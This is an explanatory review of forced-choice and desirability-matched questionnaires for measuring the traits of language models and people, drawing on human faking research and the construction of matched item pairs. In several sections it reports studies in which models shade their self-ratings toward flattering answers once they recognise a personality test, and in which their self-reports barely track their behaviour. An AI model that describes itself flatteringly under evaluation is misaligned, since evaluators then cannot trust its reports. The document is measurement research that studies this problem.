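# Forced-choice and desirability-matched questionnaires for measuring AI values and traits

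## Why self-ratings flatter and how a forced choice answers this

A forced-choice questionnaire is a psychological test in which respondents see statements in small groups and pick the one that describes them best. Psychologists devised the format in the 1940s because people who rate statements one at a time tend to give answers that make them look good, especially when a job depends on the result. Researchers have since used it to test large language models (LLMs), whose self-ratings also tend to be flattering.

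### Ratings, traits and keying

Personality questionnaires mostly rely on self-report, meaning that respondents describe themselves and nobody checks the description against their behavior. The questions are usually Likert items, which are statements that the respondent rates on a scale, for example from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Each statement is meant to measure a trait, and the simplest way to score a trait is to average the respondent's ratings of its statements.

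The most widely used set of traits is the Big Five: openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (diligence and order), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (consideration for others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and handle stress badly). Psychologists meant these as neutral descriptions, but most people would prefer to be low in neuroticism and high in the other four.

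Keying is the direction in which a statement counts towards its trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give two examples for neuroticism. "I worry about things" is positively keyed because agreeing with it raises the score. "I keep my cool" is negatively keyed because agreeing with it lowers the score, so the researcher flips the rating before averaging. On a five-point scale, a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. Test authors mix both keyings to guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content. If a respondent gives 4 to both statements, the second 4 flips to a 2, so the habit cancels out and the average is 3, the middle of the scale.

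Socially desirable responding, which means answering in the direction people generally approve of instead of accurately, does not cancel out. Someone whose accurate answer to both statements is 3, but who wants to seem calm, might give 2 to "I worry about things" and 4 to "I keep my cool". Flipping the 4 turns it into a 2, so both ratings are now 2 and the score matches that of someone who really is fairly calm.

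Meyer and colleagues put the difference into a formula. They treat each rating as

rating = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level on the trait, k is +1 for a positively keyed statement and −1 for a negatively keyed one, and b is a lean towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. Over many statements, the positively keyed ratings average θ + b and the negatively keyed ones 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between these averages equals θ − m, with b gone. Half their sum, minus m, equals b. Desirable answering follows the content of the statements, so it ends up in θ, where the formula cannot separate it from the trait.

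In LLMs, the lean b towards one end of the scale is large. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. Depending on the trait, the lean accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. A replacement for Likert items therefore has to handle answers driven by the scale or the option label, as well as answers driven by social desirability.

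### The shift in language models

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) made desirable answering a recognised problem for LLMs. The experiment used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with a five-point scale and varied how many statements a model saw at once, from 1 to 20. Each batch went into a new session, so the model couldn't see earlier statements. A model that sees twenty statements together has much more evidence that it is taking a personality test than a model that sees only one.

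GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading model, moved towards the desirable end on all five traits:

| Trait | Score, 1 statement per prompt | Score, 20 statements per prompt | Size of shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

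The last column gives the shift in standard deviations of human scores on the trait. The average was 1.20, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above roughly 88% of it. Salecha and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and found the skew in all of them. Between batches of 1 and batches of 10, GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by only 0.18. The results changed little when they paraphrased the statements, shuffled their order or varied the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is.

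The models may have shifted their answers because they recognised a test. When shown five of the statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did so only about half the time. Better evidence comes from a variant in which GPT-4 was told in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers then shifted about as far with a single question as they did with batches of five. Because the prompt was still short, length alone cannot explain that result.

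Acquiescence cannot be the whole explanation either. When Salecha and colleagues reworded every statement to be negatively keyed, the shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations, but blanket agreement with such statements would have lowered scores for extraversion, conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness. Still, the rewording halved the effect, which suggests that some of it came from how the statements were worded.

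The single-statement scores are harder to interpret. Four of GPT-4's five scores are within about a third of a point of 3, which may reflect a default to the middle of the scale when there is no context rather than a candid self-description. Meyer and colleagues also presented their statements one at a time and found that models clustered near the midpoint of each trait. The batch experiment shows that the ratings move with context and in which direction, but not which set of ratings is closer to the truth, if either is.

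Explanations of the cause are mostly conjecture. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), co-author Johannes Eichstaedt pointed to human behaviour in the training text and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training step that rewards answers people prefer. Aadesh Salecha thought it was hard to attribute the effect to any one phase of training.

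The models in that experiment are now old, but the pattern appears in newer ones too. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, instructed nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make a good impression and found large shifts in their answers to Likert items. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, applied the batch design to questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model saw all the questions together. O'Malley cautions that a longer prompt may also make a model's tone more clinical, or change its answers in some other way unrelated to sensing an evaluation. The same caution applies to the original experiment.

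### Choosing between equally attractive statements

A forced-choice block is a set of statements, usually two to four, that the respondent chooses between or ranks by how well they fit. Okada and colleagues built an inventory of thirty such blocks for LLMs, each with two statements. One block pairs "Pay attention to details" with "Enjoy thinking about things".

A statement about paying attention to detail counts towards conscientiousness, and one about enjoying thought counts towards openness. Okada and colleagues had two LLM judges rate the desirability of both from 1 to 9, and they scored 8.17 and 8.10. On Likert items, a respondent eager to impress can give both statements a 7, which raises both trait scores. A forced choice makes the respondent pick one, and because the two are about equally desirable, the wish to impress gives little reason to prefer either. The respondent's actual traits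 are then more likely to decide the choice, though the order of the statements or chance can still decide it.

Suppose a questionnaire paired the statement about attention to detail with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas", which comes from the same inventory and has a desirability rating of 2.63. Attention to detail is obviously the more flattering choice, so a careful respondent would pick it, but so would a careless one who wanted to look good, and the answer would hardly distinguish them. Okada and colleagues instead pair the statement about abstract ideas with "Worry about things", rated 2.70, so that either choice admits a weakness. Desirability matching means building each block from statements that raters judged about equally desirable.

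Their inventory uses a graded version of the format. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (left statement much more accurate) to 7 (right statement much more accurate), which records how strong the preference is. However, they can avoid choosing by always answering 4, the midpoint.

A forced choice loses information that a rating would keep. Someone who is both meticulous and curious may slightly prefer "Pay attention to details" to a statement about curiosity, and so may someone who is neither. Simply counting such choices gives ipsative scores, which show only how strong a respondent's traits are relative to one another.

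Plantz (2024), in *Advancing Validity Evidence and Methodology for Forced-Choice Assessment*, traces forced choice to dissatisfaction with the rating scales and yes-no questionnaires of the 1940s. These asked questions such as "Do you daydream frequently?", to which any job applicant could see the right answer. Jurgensen published one of the earliest forced-choice instruments, the Classification Inventory, in 1944, and Sisson's New Army Rating Scale followed in 1948. Sisson reported that his scale gave more valid ratings than the army's previous system. By 1951 Travers was calling the format flawed and unnecessary, while Gordon defended it. Matching on desirability owes most to Allen Edwards, who showed in 1953 that the more desirable one group of students judged a trait to be, the more likely a second group was to claim it. His Edwards Personal Preference Schedule paired statements of roughly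 equal desirability. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Edwards Personal Preference Schedule (revised)*, the 1959 edition had 225 items for 15 personality variables, with statements such as "I like to do new and different things".

### More accurate, less flattering or noisier

After a decade of research on Edwards's schedule, Stricker (1963) concluded in *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule* that it had reduced the influence of social desirability. But Stricker saw little justification for assuming that its scales measured the traits Edwards intended, or that they predicted much of social importance, apart from a link between the Achievement scale and success in school.

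The same doubt applies to LLMs. If a forced choice makes a model's answers less flattering, they may also have become more accurate, or noisier, or neither. A model that picked at random from every pair, or answered 4 to every graded pair, would show no skew toward desirable answers, but its answers would contain no information about its traits.

The more flattering answer can also be the more realistic one. O'Malley instructed models to answer as a random member of the public. On the anxiety questions, they averaged between 13.0 and 15.8 points out of 21 when given the questions one at a time, and between 7.6 and 10.1 when given the whole questionnaire. The lower scores are more flattering and also closer to the general population's average of about 3, though O'Malley offers the population figures only for orientation.

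A favourable self-rating can also be accurate. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 rated itself an average of 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness, where people average 3.55, and 2.11 on neuroticism, where people average 3.04. On extraversion, which people also approve of, it averaged 3.10, slightly below the human 3.18. GPT-5 may have favoured desirable answers on the first two traits but not on extraversion, or it may equally have given a fair description of a model trained to be diligent and even-tempered. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

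To tell accuracy apart from the other two outcomes, researchers need a standard outside the questionnaire. They can assign a model a persona with known trait levels and check how closely the scores match them. This check, called recovery, tests whether the format transmits a profile, but the researchers wrote that profile themselves. They can also compare the scores with what the model does in other tasks. Consistent answers can't replace either check. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports on 11 models. Under assigned personas, their Big Five self-reports were about as internally consistent as people's, with average coefficients between 0.79 and 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, but the self-reports correlated with the models' behaviour at about 0.06 to 0.07.

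## What forced choice does to faking in people

Psychologists call it faking when people deliberately distort their answers to make a good impression. To study it, researchers can ask people for honest answers and for answers meant to impress, then compare the scores. Both sets of answers are still self-descriptions, but the difference shows how far a motive to impress moves the scores. Most of the evidence on whether forced choice reduces faking comes from job selection, where applicants have an obvious reason to fake.

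### Instructed fakers and real applicants

In laboratory experiments, researchers tell participants to "fake good", which means making the best possible impression, usually as an imagined job applicant. Either the same people answer once honestly and once under this instruction (a within-subject experiment), or one group answers honestly and another fakes (a between-subject experiment). Researchers express the difference between honest and faked scores in standard deviations.

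Because the instruction makes nearly everyone fake, these experiments measure how much people can fake, which may be more than they normally do. People can fake a lot on Likert items. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1999 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and Ones in which the same people answered both honestly and faking. When faking, they scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on agreeableness and 0.93 higher on emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism.

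Field studies compare job applicants with people who are not applying for a job. Applicants have a real motive to fake, but researchers don't have their honest answers to compare, and the groups may differ for other reasons, such as applicants taking the test more seriously. The score gaps are smaller than in laboratory studies. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Birkeland and colleagues, applicants scored higher than non-applicants on Likert items, by 0.13 standard deviations on extraversion and 0.52 on conscientiousness.

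### How far forced-choice scores still move

Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, pooled 82 samples with 106,266 people and separated ipsative questionnaires from quasi-ipsative ones. If a questionnaire has 20 pairs and each choice adds one point to the trait that the chosen statement measures, everyone's scores add up to 20, so the scores are ipsative. If some statements are negatively keyed, so that choosing one subtracts a point, the totals can vary between people within limits, and the scores are quasi-ipsative.

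On conscientiousness, which format did better depended on the kind of study. The table gives the shift in standard deviations, after a correction for the unreliability of the questionnaires:

| Comparison | Quasi-ipsative | Ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, honest and faking | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| Separate honest and faking groups | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Applicants and non-applicants | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Martínez and Salgado conclude that quasi-ipsative questionnaires resist faking best. The first row supports this, but the other two suggest the opposite. The figure of 1.27 also comes from only six samples totaling 366 people.

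The fixed total may help explain that large shift. On an ipsative questionnaire, a respondent can gain points on conscientiousness only by giving up points elsewhere, and someone who knows what employers want can take those points from traits that employers value less. In the same six samples, extraversion rose by 1.02 while agreeableness fell by 0.63, although the estimate for agreeableness is very uncertain. A small average shift across all traits is weak evidence of honesty, because the fixed total means that the average number of points per trait cannot rise, however much people fake.

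Martínez and Salgado also found less faking among applicants than in experiments, and they suggest that faking may be partly a laboratory phenomenon. Across all forced-choice formats, the uncorrected shift in emotional stability was 0.32 in within-subject experiments and −0.10 among applicants, who scored slightly lower than non-applicants. For conscientiousness, however, the shift was nearly the same, at 0.40 in the experiments and 0.35 among applicants.

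Their comparison with Likert items, again for applicants and without the correction, has a similar exception:

| Trait | Likert items | Quasi-ipsative | Ipsative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.37 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| Openness | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Quasi-ipsative questionnaires reduced score inflation on four traits but left it almost unchanged on conscientiousness. This exception is a problem because conscientiousness predicts job performance and applicants have good reason to exaggerate it.

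*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) found a much smaller overall inflation of 0.06 standard deviations, though conscientiousness scores still rose by 0.23. Martínez and Salgado object that more than 120,000 of the participants came from one study of a US Army test. The supposedly honest group in that study took the test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them that it was only for research. If they believed the result counted, both groups were trying to impress, and the difference between them would be small in any format.

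The two meta-analyses also disagree about scoring. Cao and Drasgow found that questionnaires with normative scores, which allow comparisons between people, resisted faking most. Martínez and Salgado say Cao and Drasgow misclassified several quasi-ipsative questionnaires.

Both took their figures for Likert items from earlier meta-analyses, so the two formats had different respondents and often different settings. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, avoided this by using only studies that tested matched questionnaires in both formats. According to a summary by Stehlík (2024), in *Fighting with faking in personality assessments*, forced choice was still less affected by faking, though not immune to it. All three meta-analyses therefore found that forced choice reduces faking on average but does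 not eliminate it. Their findings differ on how much faking remains and which kind of questionnaire works best.

### A smaller shift without a better ranking

Results vary more across the primary studies. Christiansen, Burns and Montgomery (2005) obtained one of the results most favourable to forced choice. According to Martínez and Salgado, faking in that study raised forced-choice scores by 0.26 standard deviations and Likert scores by 0.96. Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, cite figures from the same paper that show a smaller gap. When participants imagined applying for a sales job, conscientiousness and extraversion rose by 0.40 and 0.47 in the forced-choice format, and by 0.68 and 0.74 on Likert items. In another of the paper's experiments, forced-choice scores from people who were faking still correlated moderately with supervisors'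 ratings of their job performance, while Likert scores did not.

Heggestad, Morrison and colleagues (2006) also found that average scores shifted less with forced choice, except on conscientiousness, where the two formats did about equally badly. But forced choice was no better than Likert items at preserving how people ranked against one another when they answered honestly. This ranking matters more than the average to an employer who hires the top scorers, because a shift that was the same for everyone wouldn't change who gets hired.

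Wetzel and colleagues found the same split between averages and individuals in a larger experiment. They assigned each of 1,867 people to one of three versions of a Big Five questionnaire. The first had 20 blocks of three statements matched on desirability. The second had the same blocks, except that seven of them combined a clearly desirable statement with two neutral or undesirable ones. The third presented the statements as Likert items. Everyone answered honestly first, and later as if applying to a master's programme in psychology that wanted reliable, outgoing and emotionally stable students.

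Conscientiousness scores rose by 0.47 standard deviations in the matched version, 0.63 in the partly mismatched version and 1.62 on Likert items. Experts also filled in the questionnaire as the imagined university would have wished, which gives a rough estimate of the largest possible gain. They scored 0.74 standard deviations above the honest average in the matched version and 3.06 on Likert items. Participants therefore achieved about 64% of the experts' gain in the matched version and 53% on Likert items. On this trait, at least, forced choice reduced the gain from faking but not the share of the possible gain that people achieved.

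Faked scores from the matched version were also no more useful than faked Likert scores. Wetzel and colleagues correlated the traits with outcomes such as social activities, health and cognitive ability. Where experts had predicted a link, the average correlation fell when people faked, from 0.19 to about 0.10 in the matched version and from 0.22 to about 0.10 on Likert items.

### Whether people can still spot the best answer

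The partly mismatched version was easier to fake, which supports desirability matching. Huber and colleagues tested whether tighter matching helps further. Their software paired statements whose desirability, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.20 in one version and at most 0.10 in the other. An instruction to fake good raised scores by an average of 0.28 standard deviations with the looser rule and 0.27 with the stricter one, compared with 0.81 on Likert items. Avoiding obvious mismatches seems to matter more than refining pairs that already match fairly well.

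Fakers also changed their strategy, which the averages don't show. With the strict rule, they raised their scores on cooperativeness by 0.76 standard deviations, while their scores on sensitivity fell by 0.21. They raised drive by 0.56 but structure, the tendency to be orderly, by only 0.20. They could no longer choose statements by general desirability, so they seem to have chosen the ones they thought an employer would prefer.

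*Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures* (Cao, 2016) found the same selectivity with vocational interests. Among 1,559 people, forced choice reduced inflation on interests unrelated to the target job, but not on the interest that matched it. *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad* (Young, 2018) found no reduction in faking for the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

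Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), in *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response*, asked 436 people how an ideal applicant would rank the statements in each block. They varied the job and how closely the statements were matched for desirability. If a block hides the flattering answer, people should disagree about what it is. They agreed only slightly on the most closely matched blocks, and noticeably more as the matching became poorer. But even in the closely matched blocks, the desirability of the statements differed from job to job, so a block that is balanced for one job may have an obvious best answer for another.

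### Falling back on the truth

When people cannot tell which option looks best, they may not choose the one that describes them best, although designers of forced-choice questionnaires assume they will. According to *How do applicants fake?* (Fuechtenhans and Brown, 2022), a respondent facing a closely matched block may give up on impressing and answer honestly, rank the statements at random, or look for further clues to what the employer wants. Only honest answers make the scores more accurate. Random ranking adds noise, and Huber and colleagues' participants appear to have looked for clues. Clues may also come from the block itself, since a statement's desirability can change when it appears next to others. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* (Frick, 2022) presents a statistical model for estimating how easily people can fake each block. As Fuechtenhans and Brown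 report, mismatched blocks were easier to fake, but careful matching did not make every block harder.

If most people fell back on the truth, their faked scores should resemble their honest ones. In the experiment by Wetzel and colleagues, the two correlated at only 0.13 to 0.36 in the matched version, depending on the trait, and at 0.19 to 0.31 on Likert items. This is poor support for the assumption, even though forced-choice scores were less reliable to begin with, which lowers such correlations, and the instruction described the ideal candidate in enough detail to guide participants' answers.

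Huber and colleagues found slightly more support for forced choice. When people were told to fake good, their Likert scores predicted outcomes such as grades and work behaviour as well as honest scores did, with an average correlation of 0.15. But this correlation came almost entirely from a general factor, a tendency for all of a person's scores to rise and fall together, which may reflect how well the person understands what a good employee looks like. Removing that factor reduced the correlation to 0.01 for Likert scores but only from 0.14 to 0.07 for strictly matched pairs, so the matched pairs may have kept some information about individual traits.

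This assumption may not hold for language models. A person who gives up on looking good can still draw on memories of how they usually behave, but a model may have no accurate self-description apart from the flattering one. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found very weak correlations between models' self-reports and their behaviour, which gives little reason to think they have one. A model with an assigned persona can fall back on the description in its prompt, so good results with personas could exaggerate how well forced choice works when a model answers as itself.

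A model may also notice differences in desirability that people miss. Van Geert, Orhon and colleagues (2016), in *Study Protocol on Intentional Distortion in Personality Assessment*, expected more able people to be better at finding the advantageous answer in a forced-choice block. Wetzel and colleagues found almost no link between intelligence and successful faking in their matched version (correlations of −0.01 and −0.04 on two measures). But many of their participants were students, who probably varied less in ability than the general population. The result also does not show what a language model can detect.

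Small differences in desirability could matter more when testing a model than when testing people. People differ in what they regard as desirable (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026, *When perceptions of social desirability differ*), so a slight imbalance in a pair will push some respondents one way and some the other. A single model that answers the same pair many times may apply the same judgement every time. For example, Okada and colleagues' statements about attention to detail and enjoying thought had desirability ratings less than a tenth of a point apart. They are practically equal for most people, but a model instructed to fake good might still choose the attention to detail statement every time.

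Researchers could test this with Hughes and colleagues' method, by asking several models for the ideal answer to each matched block and measuring how often they agree. Strong agreement would mean the models can still find a flattering option. Even if they rarely agree, they may not answer the questionnaire accurately, because a model that sees no flattering option and has no accurate answer may choose whichever statement comes first.

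## Rating statements for desirability and pairing them

To match statements on desirability, test developers need a desirability rating for each statement and a way to group statements with similar ratings into blocks. Okada and colleagues' inventory for language models is a useful example because they published the rating prompt, the pairing rules and all thirty pairs.

### Rating the statements

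They started from a public-domain questionnaire of 100 Big Five statements by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. They left out two statements about voting, because how people vote also depends on their politics, their country's institutions and whether they are eligible.

The two LLM judges were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt asked them to rate how desirable each characteristic is "for an adult person", from 1 (very undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (very desirable). This wording came from earlier studies with human raters. Each prompt contained 25 statements, so one pass through the questionnaire took four prompts. Each model made 30 passes, with the statements in a new random order each time, which evens out any influence from neighbouring statements. A statement's desirability score is the average of its 60 ratings.

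The ratings were very consistent. Agreement between single passes by the same model was 0.975 for GPT-5 and 0.980 for Gemini, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The two models' average ratings correlated at r = 0.993. But thirty passes by one model are not independent ratings, and both models could be wrong in the same way about what people find desirable.

To check for this, Okada and colleagues used published ratings of 500 English trait adjectives by large samples of people. They drew 100 of the adjectives at random and had both models rate them ten times. Each model's average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human ratings.

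This check used adjectives, but the inventory consists of sentences. A model may rate single words much as people do, yet rate a sentence such as "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists" differently from them.

A correlation of 0.95 is also less precise than it sounds. The desirability scores in the finished inventory have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. If the models' ratings of sentences followed human ratings as closely as their ratings of adjectives did, a prediction of the human rating would typically be off by about

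2.9 × √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.9 points

which is far more than the gaps of a few hundredths of a point that separate most of the paired statements. When a list contains both very good and very bad traits, raters can reach a high correlation mainly by agreeing on which are which. Matching requires them to agree on small differences between two good traits or two bad ones. The direct test would be to have people rate the inventory's 60 sentences and recalculate the gap in every pair.

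### Choosing the pairs

The remaining 98 statements can form 4,753 pairs. Okada and colleagues considered only pairs whose statements measure different traits and used an optimisation program to choose thirty of these pairs in two stages.

Let sⱼ be the desirability score of statement j, and let xⱼₖ be 1 if statements j and k form a pair in the inventory and 0 if they don't. The first stage makes the largest gap, G, as small as possible:

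minimise G, where |sⱼ − sₖ| · xⱼₖ ≤ G for every possible pair

A pair that is not in the inventory has x = 0, so it meets this condition however large its gap. The second stage keeps the smallest G from the first and makes the total squared gap as small as possible:

minimise Σ (sⱼ − sₖ)² · xⱼₖ, where no chosen pair has a gap larger than G

Each stage prevents a different problem. Suppose one set of three pairs has gaps of 0, 0 and 0.30, and another has three gaps of 0.18. The first set has the smaller total squared gap (0.090 against 0.097), but the first stage rules it out because one of its pairs has a noticeably better answer. On its own, though, the first stage could leave thirty pairs with gaps of 0.18 even if most of those gaps could be close to zero.

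The program also had to keep the inventory balanced and could use each statement only once. Every trait had to appear in exactly 12 pairs, and every combination of two traits in exactly three. Between 40% and 60% of the pairs had to join a positively keyed statement to a negatively keyed one, and each keying had to make up at least 30% of a trait's statements. Without such rules, the program could fill the inventory with the traits whose statements matched best in desirability, and the inventory would barely measure the other traits.

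In the resulting inventory, the largest gap is 0.18 points and the average is 0.03. Since each score averages 60 ratings, a gap of 0.03 means that the two statements' ratings differ by about two points in total. These are five of the pairs:

| First statement | Score | Second statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (neuroticism, negatively keyed) | 9.00 |
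| Believe that others have good intentions (agreeableness) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (openness) | 7.62 |
| Am the life of the party (extraversion) | 6.47 | Enjoy wild flights of fantasy (openness) | 6.45 |
| Don't talk a lot (extraversion, negatively keyed) | 4.98 | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists (openness, negatively keyed) | 4.90 |
| Cut others to pieces (agreeableness, negatively keyed) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

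The second pair has the largest gap in the inventory. The fourth is one of two pairs near the middle of the scale. Of the other 28 pairs, 16 consist of desirable statements and 12 of undesirable ones. Twelve pairs combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one, the fewest the rules allowed, and all twelve contain a neuroticism statement. This limits what can be learned from the answers about a respondent's overall level.

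The pairs at the ends of the scale may be less well matched than they look. "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both scored 9.00, which means both models gave them the highest possible rating every time, so the scale can't show whether one is more desirable than the other. Likewise, "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself" both scored near the bottom of the scale, but many people would consider cruelty to others worse than low self-esteem. Asking raters to compare the two statements directly would reveal this difference.

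### People as raters, and blocks of three

Most test authors have used human raters. Wetzel and colleagues had 33 psychology students rate 213 statements before building the triplets for their faking experiment. They told the students that a desirable trait or behaviour "fulfills societal norms and expectations", and gave the example of giving up a bus seat to an old person. The researchers then grouped statements with the same desirability rating into triplets. One triplet is "I tend to be very particular about things", "I stay in the background" and "I have a vivid imagination".

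The reliability of the students' average ratings was 0.99, about as high as the figures for LLMs, but averaging over 33 people removes a lot of disagreement. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, 0.99 for 33 raters corresponds to only about 0.75 for one. Two passes by the same model, either GPT-5 or Gemini, agreed much more closely than two students did.

Ranking three statements also gives more information than choosing between two. A triplet of A, B and C provides three comparisons (A with B, A with C and B with C), so 60 statements yield 60 comparisons in triplets but only 30 in pairs. But the test author has to find three statements that match, and the respondent has to weigh all three at once.

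Some authors skip desirability ratings and match statements by how strongly people agree with them on Likert items. This is simpler, but as Wetzel and colleagues point out, people may agree with a statement because the behaviour is common rather than because it is desirable.

LLM ratings are a cheaper substitute for human ones. *Expanding the methodological toolbox* (Hommel, 2023) proposed them for questionnaires meant for people. The main advantage of LLM ratings is that researchers can easily collect new ones for another language or setting. However, a model's repeated answers don't show how much people disagree, as ratings from a human sample would.

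Another option is to rewrite the statements so that they sound less flattering. Wu and Yang (2025), in *Automated Item Neutralization for Non-Cognitive Scales*, had a language model do this. The rewriting weakened the link with social desirability for several statements, but not consistently. The rewritten statements still grouped into the same traits, but how strongly they were connected to those traits and their baseline level of agreement changed. Scores from the two versions were therefore not directly comparable, so rewritten statements need testing as if they were new.

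### How close a match has to be

The gaps in the LLM inventory are much smaller than those that test authors usually accept. Since rating scales differ in length, the last column expresses each gap as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating:

| Questionnaire or rule | Largest gap in a pair | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Okada and colleagues | 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 9 | 2% |
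| Huber and colleagues, strict version | 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 10% |
| Common cutoff for pairs with the same keying | 0.50 on a 5-point scale | 13% |
| Huber and colleagues, looser version | 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 20% |

The common cutoff comes from *A Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Forced-Choice Questionnaire Assembly* (Escudero, Sorrel and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that questionnaire authors usually relax the cutoff for oppositely keyed pairs, because few of them match well in desirability.

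How people fake their answer to a pair depends on the gap in desirability between its two statements. Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024), in *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, gave 283 people a graded questionnaire with 119 pairs not matched for desirability. The participants answered honestly, then as applicants for a project manager job, and finally rated how desirable each statement was for that job. The difference in desirability between the two statements in a pair correlated at 0.94 with the shift from honest to applicant answers. The predicted shift was close to zero when the statements were equally desirable.

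Schulte and colleagues recalculated the trait scores from only the 50 best-matched pairs, but the scores were no more resistant to faking. They suggest that their statistical model already gave little weight to pairs that nearly all fakers answered the same way, so leaving those pairs out changed little. The remaining pairs were also only loosely matched, with gaps in desirability of up to 1.17 points on a 7-point scale, or 20% of its length.

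This fits the small difference Huber and colleagues found between their strict and looser versions. There is little evidence that reducing the desirability gap within pairs from 10% of the scale to 2% makes scores harder for people to fake. A closer match could matter more for a model that applies the same small preference every time, but only if the ratings reflect that model's preferences.

### Matching without losing information

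Pairing should take into account each statement's loading, which is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, as well as its desirability. If an author matches only on desirability, the best-matched pairs may provide little information about the respondent. Checking every way of pairing the statements is impossible, since 60 statements can form 30 pairs in about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways.

Escudero and colleagues compared four ways of searching for a good combination of statements. A genetic algorithm builds new questionnaires from parts of earlier ones, adds random changes and keeps the versions with the most reliable scores. Simulated annealing starts with a random questionnaire, swaps statements and keeps the swaps that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some swaps that make the questionnaire worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a mediocre one. One version of simulated annealing considered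 only the questionnaire's design and the statements' desirability, while another also looked for pairs whose statements had different loadings. The fourth method generated 100 random questionnaires that met the requirements and picked the most reliable.

They simulated pools of 320 statements measuring five traits, built questionnaires of 40 or 80 pairs from them, and simulated 5,000 respondents for each questionnaire. Because the respondents' traits were known, reliability could be the squared correlation between true and estimated scores:

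| Method | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.80 |
| Simulated annealing, using loadings | 0.78 |
| Best of 100 random questionnaires | 0.76 |
| Simulated annealing, ignoring loadings | 0.73 |

Matching on desirability lowered reliability by only about 0.01 on average with the genetic algorithm. The loss rose to 0.04 for short questionnaires when the statements with the highest loadings were also the most desirable, because statements with similar desirability then had similar loadings. The methods differed most in that case, with a reliability of 0.71 for the genetic algorithm and only 0.60 for simulated annealing without loadings. The genetic algorithm took three to five minutes per questionnaire, while simulated annealing took a few seconds.

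The optimisation behind the LLM inventory finds the closest possible matches under its rules, but it ignores loadings, as does the least reliable method in the table. Taking loadings into account would require knowing them before choosing the pairs. Escudero and colleagues took their loadings from single-statement ratings and assumed that they stay the same when statements are paired. This assumption is well supported in people, with correlations above 0.90 between the two formats. A researcher could not simply reuse human loadings for an LLM, because a statement that separates careful people from careless ones may not separate models.

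### Equal averages can hide disagreement

All the methods so far treat a statement as having one true desirability, which the average rating estimates. Pavlov, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Item desirability matching in forced-choice test construction*, question this. Imagine four people rating three statements on the 9-point scale:

| Rater | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
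| First | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These statements all have the same average desirability rating, but every rater finds A and B equally desirable and A and C far apart. If A were paired with C, each person would see one statement as clearly more flattering, but people would disagree about which one.

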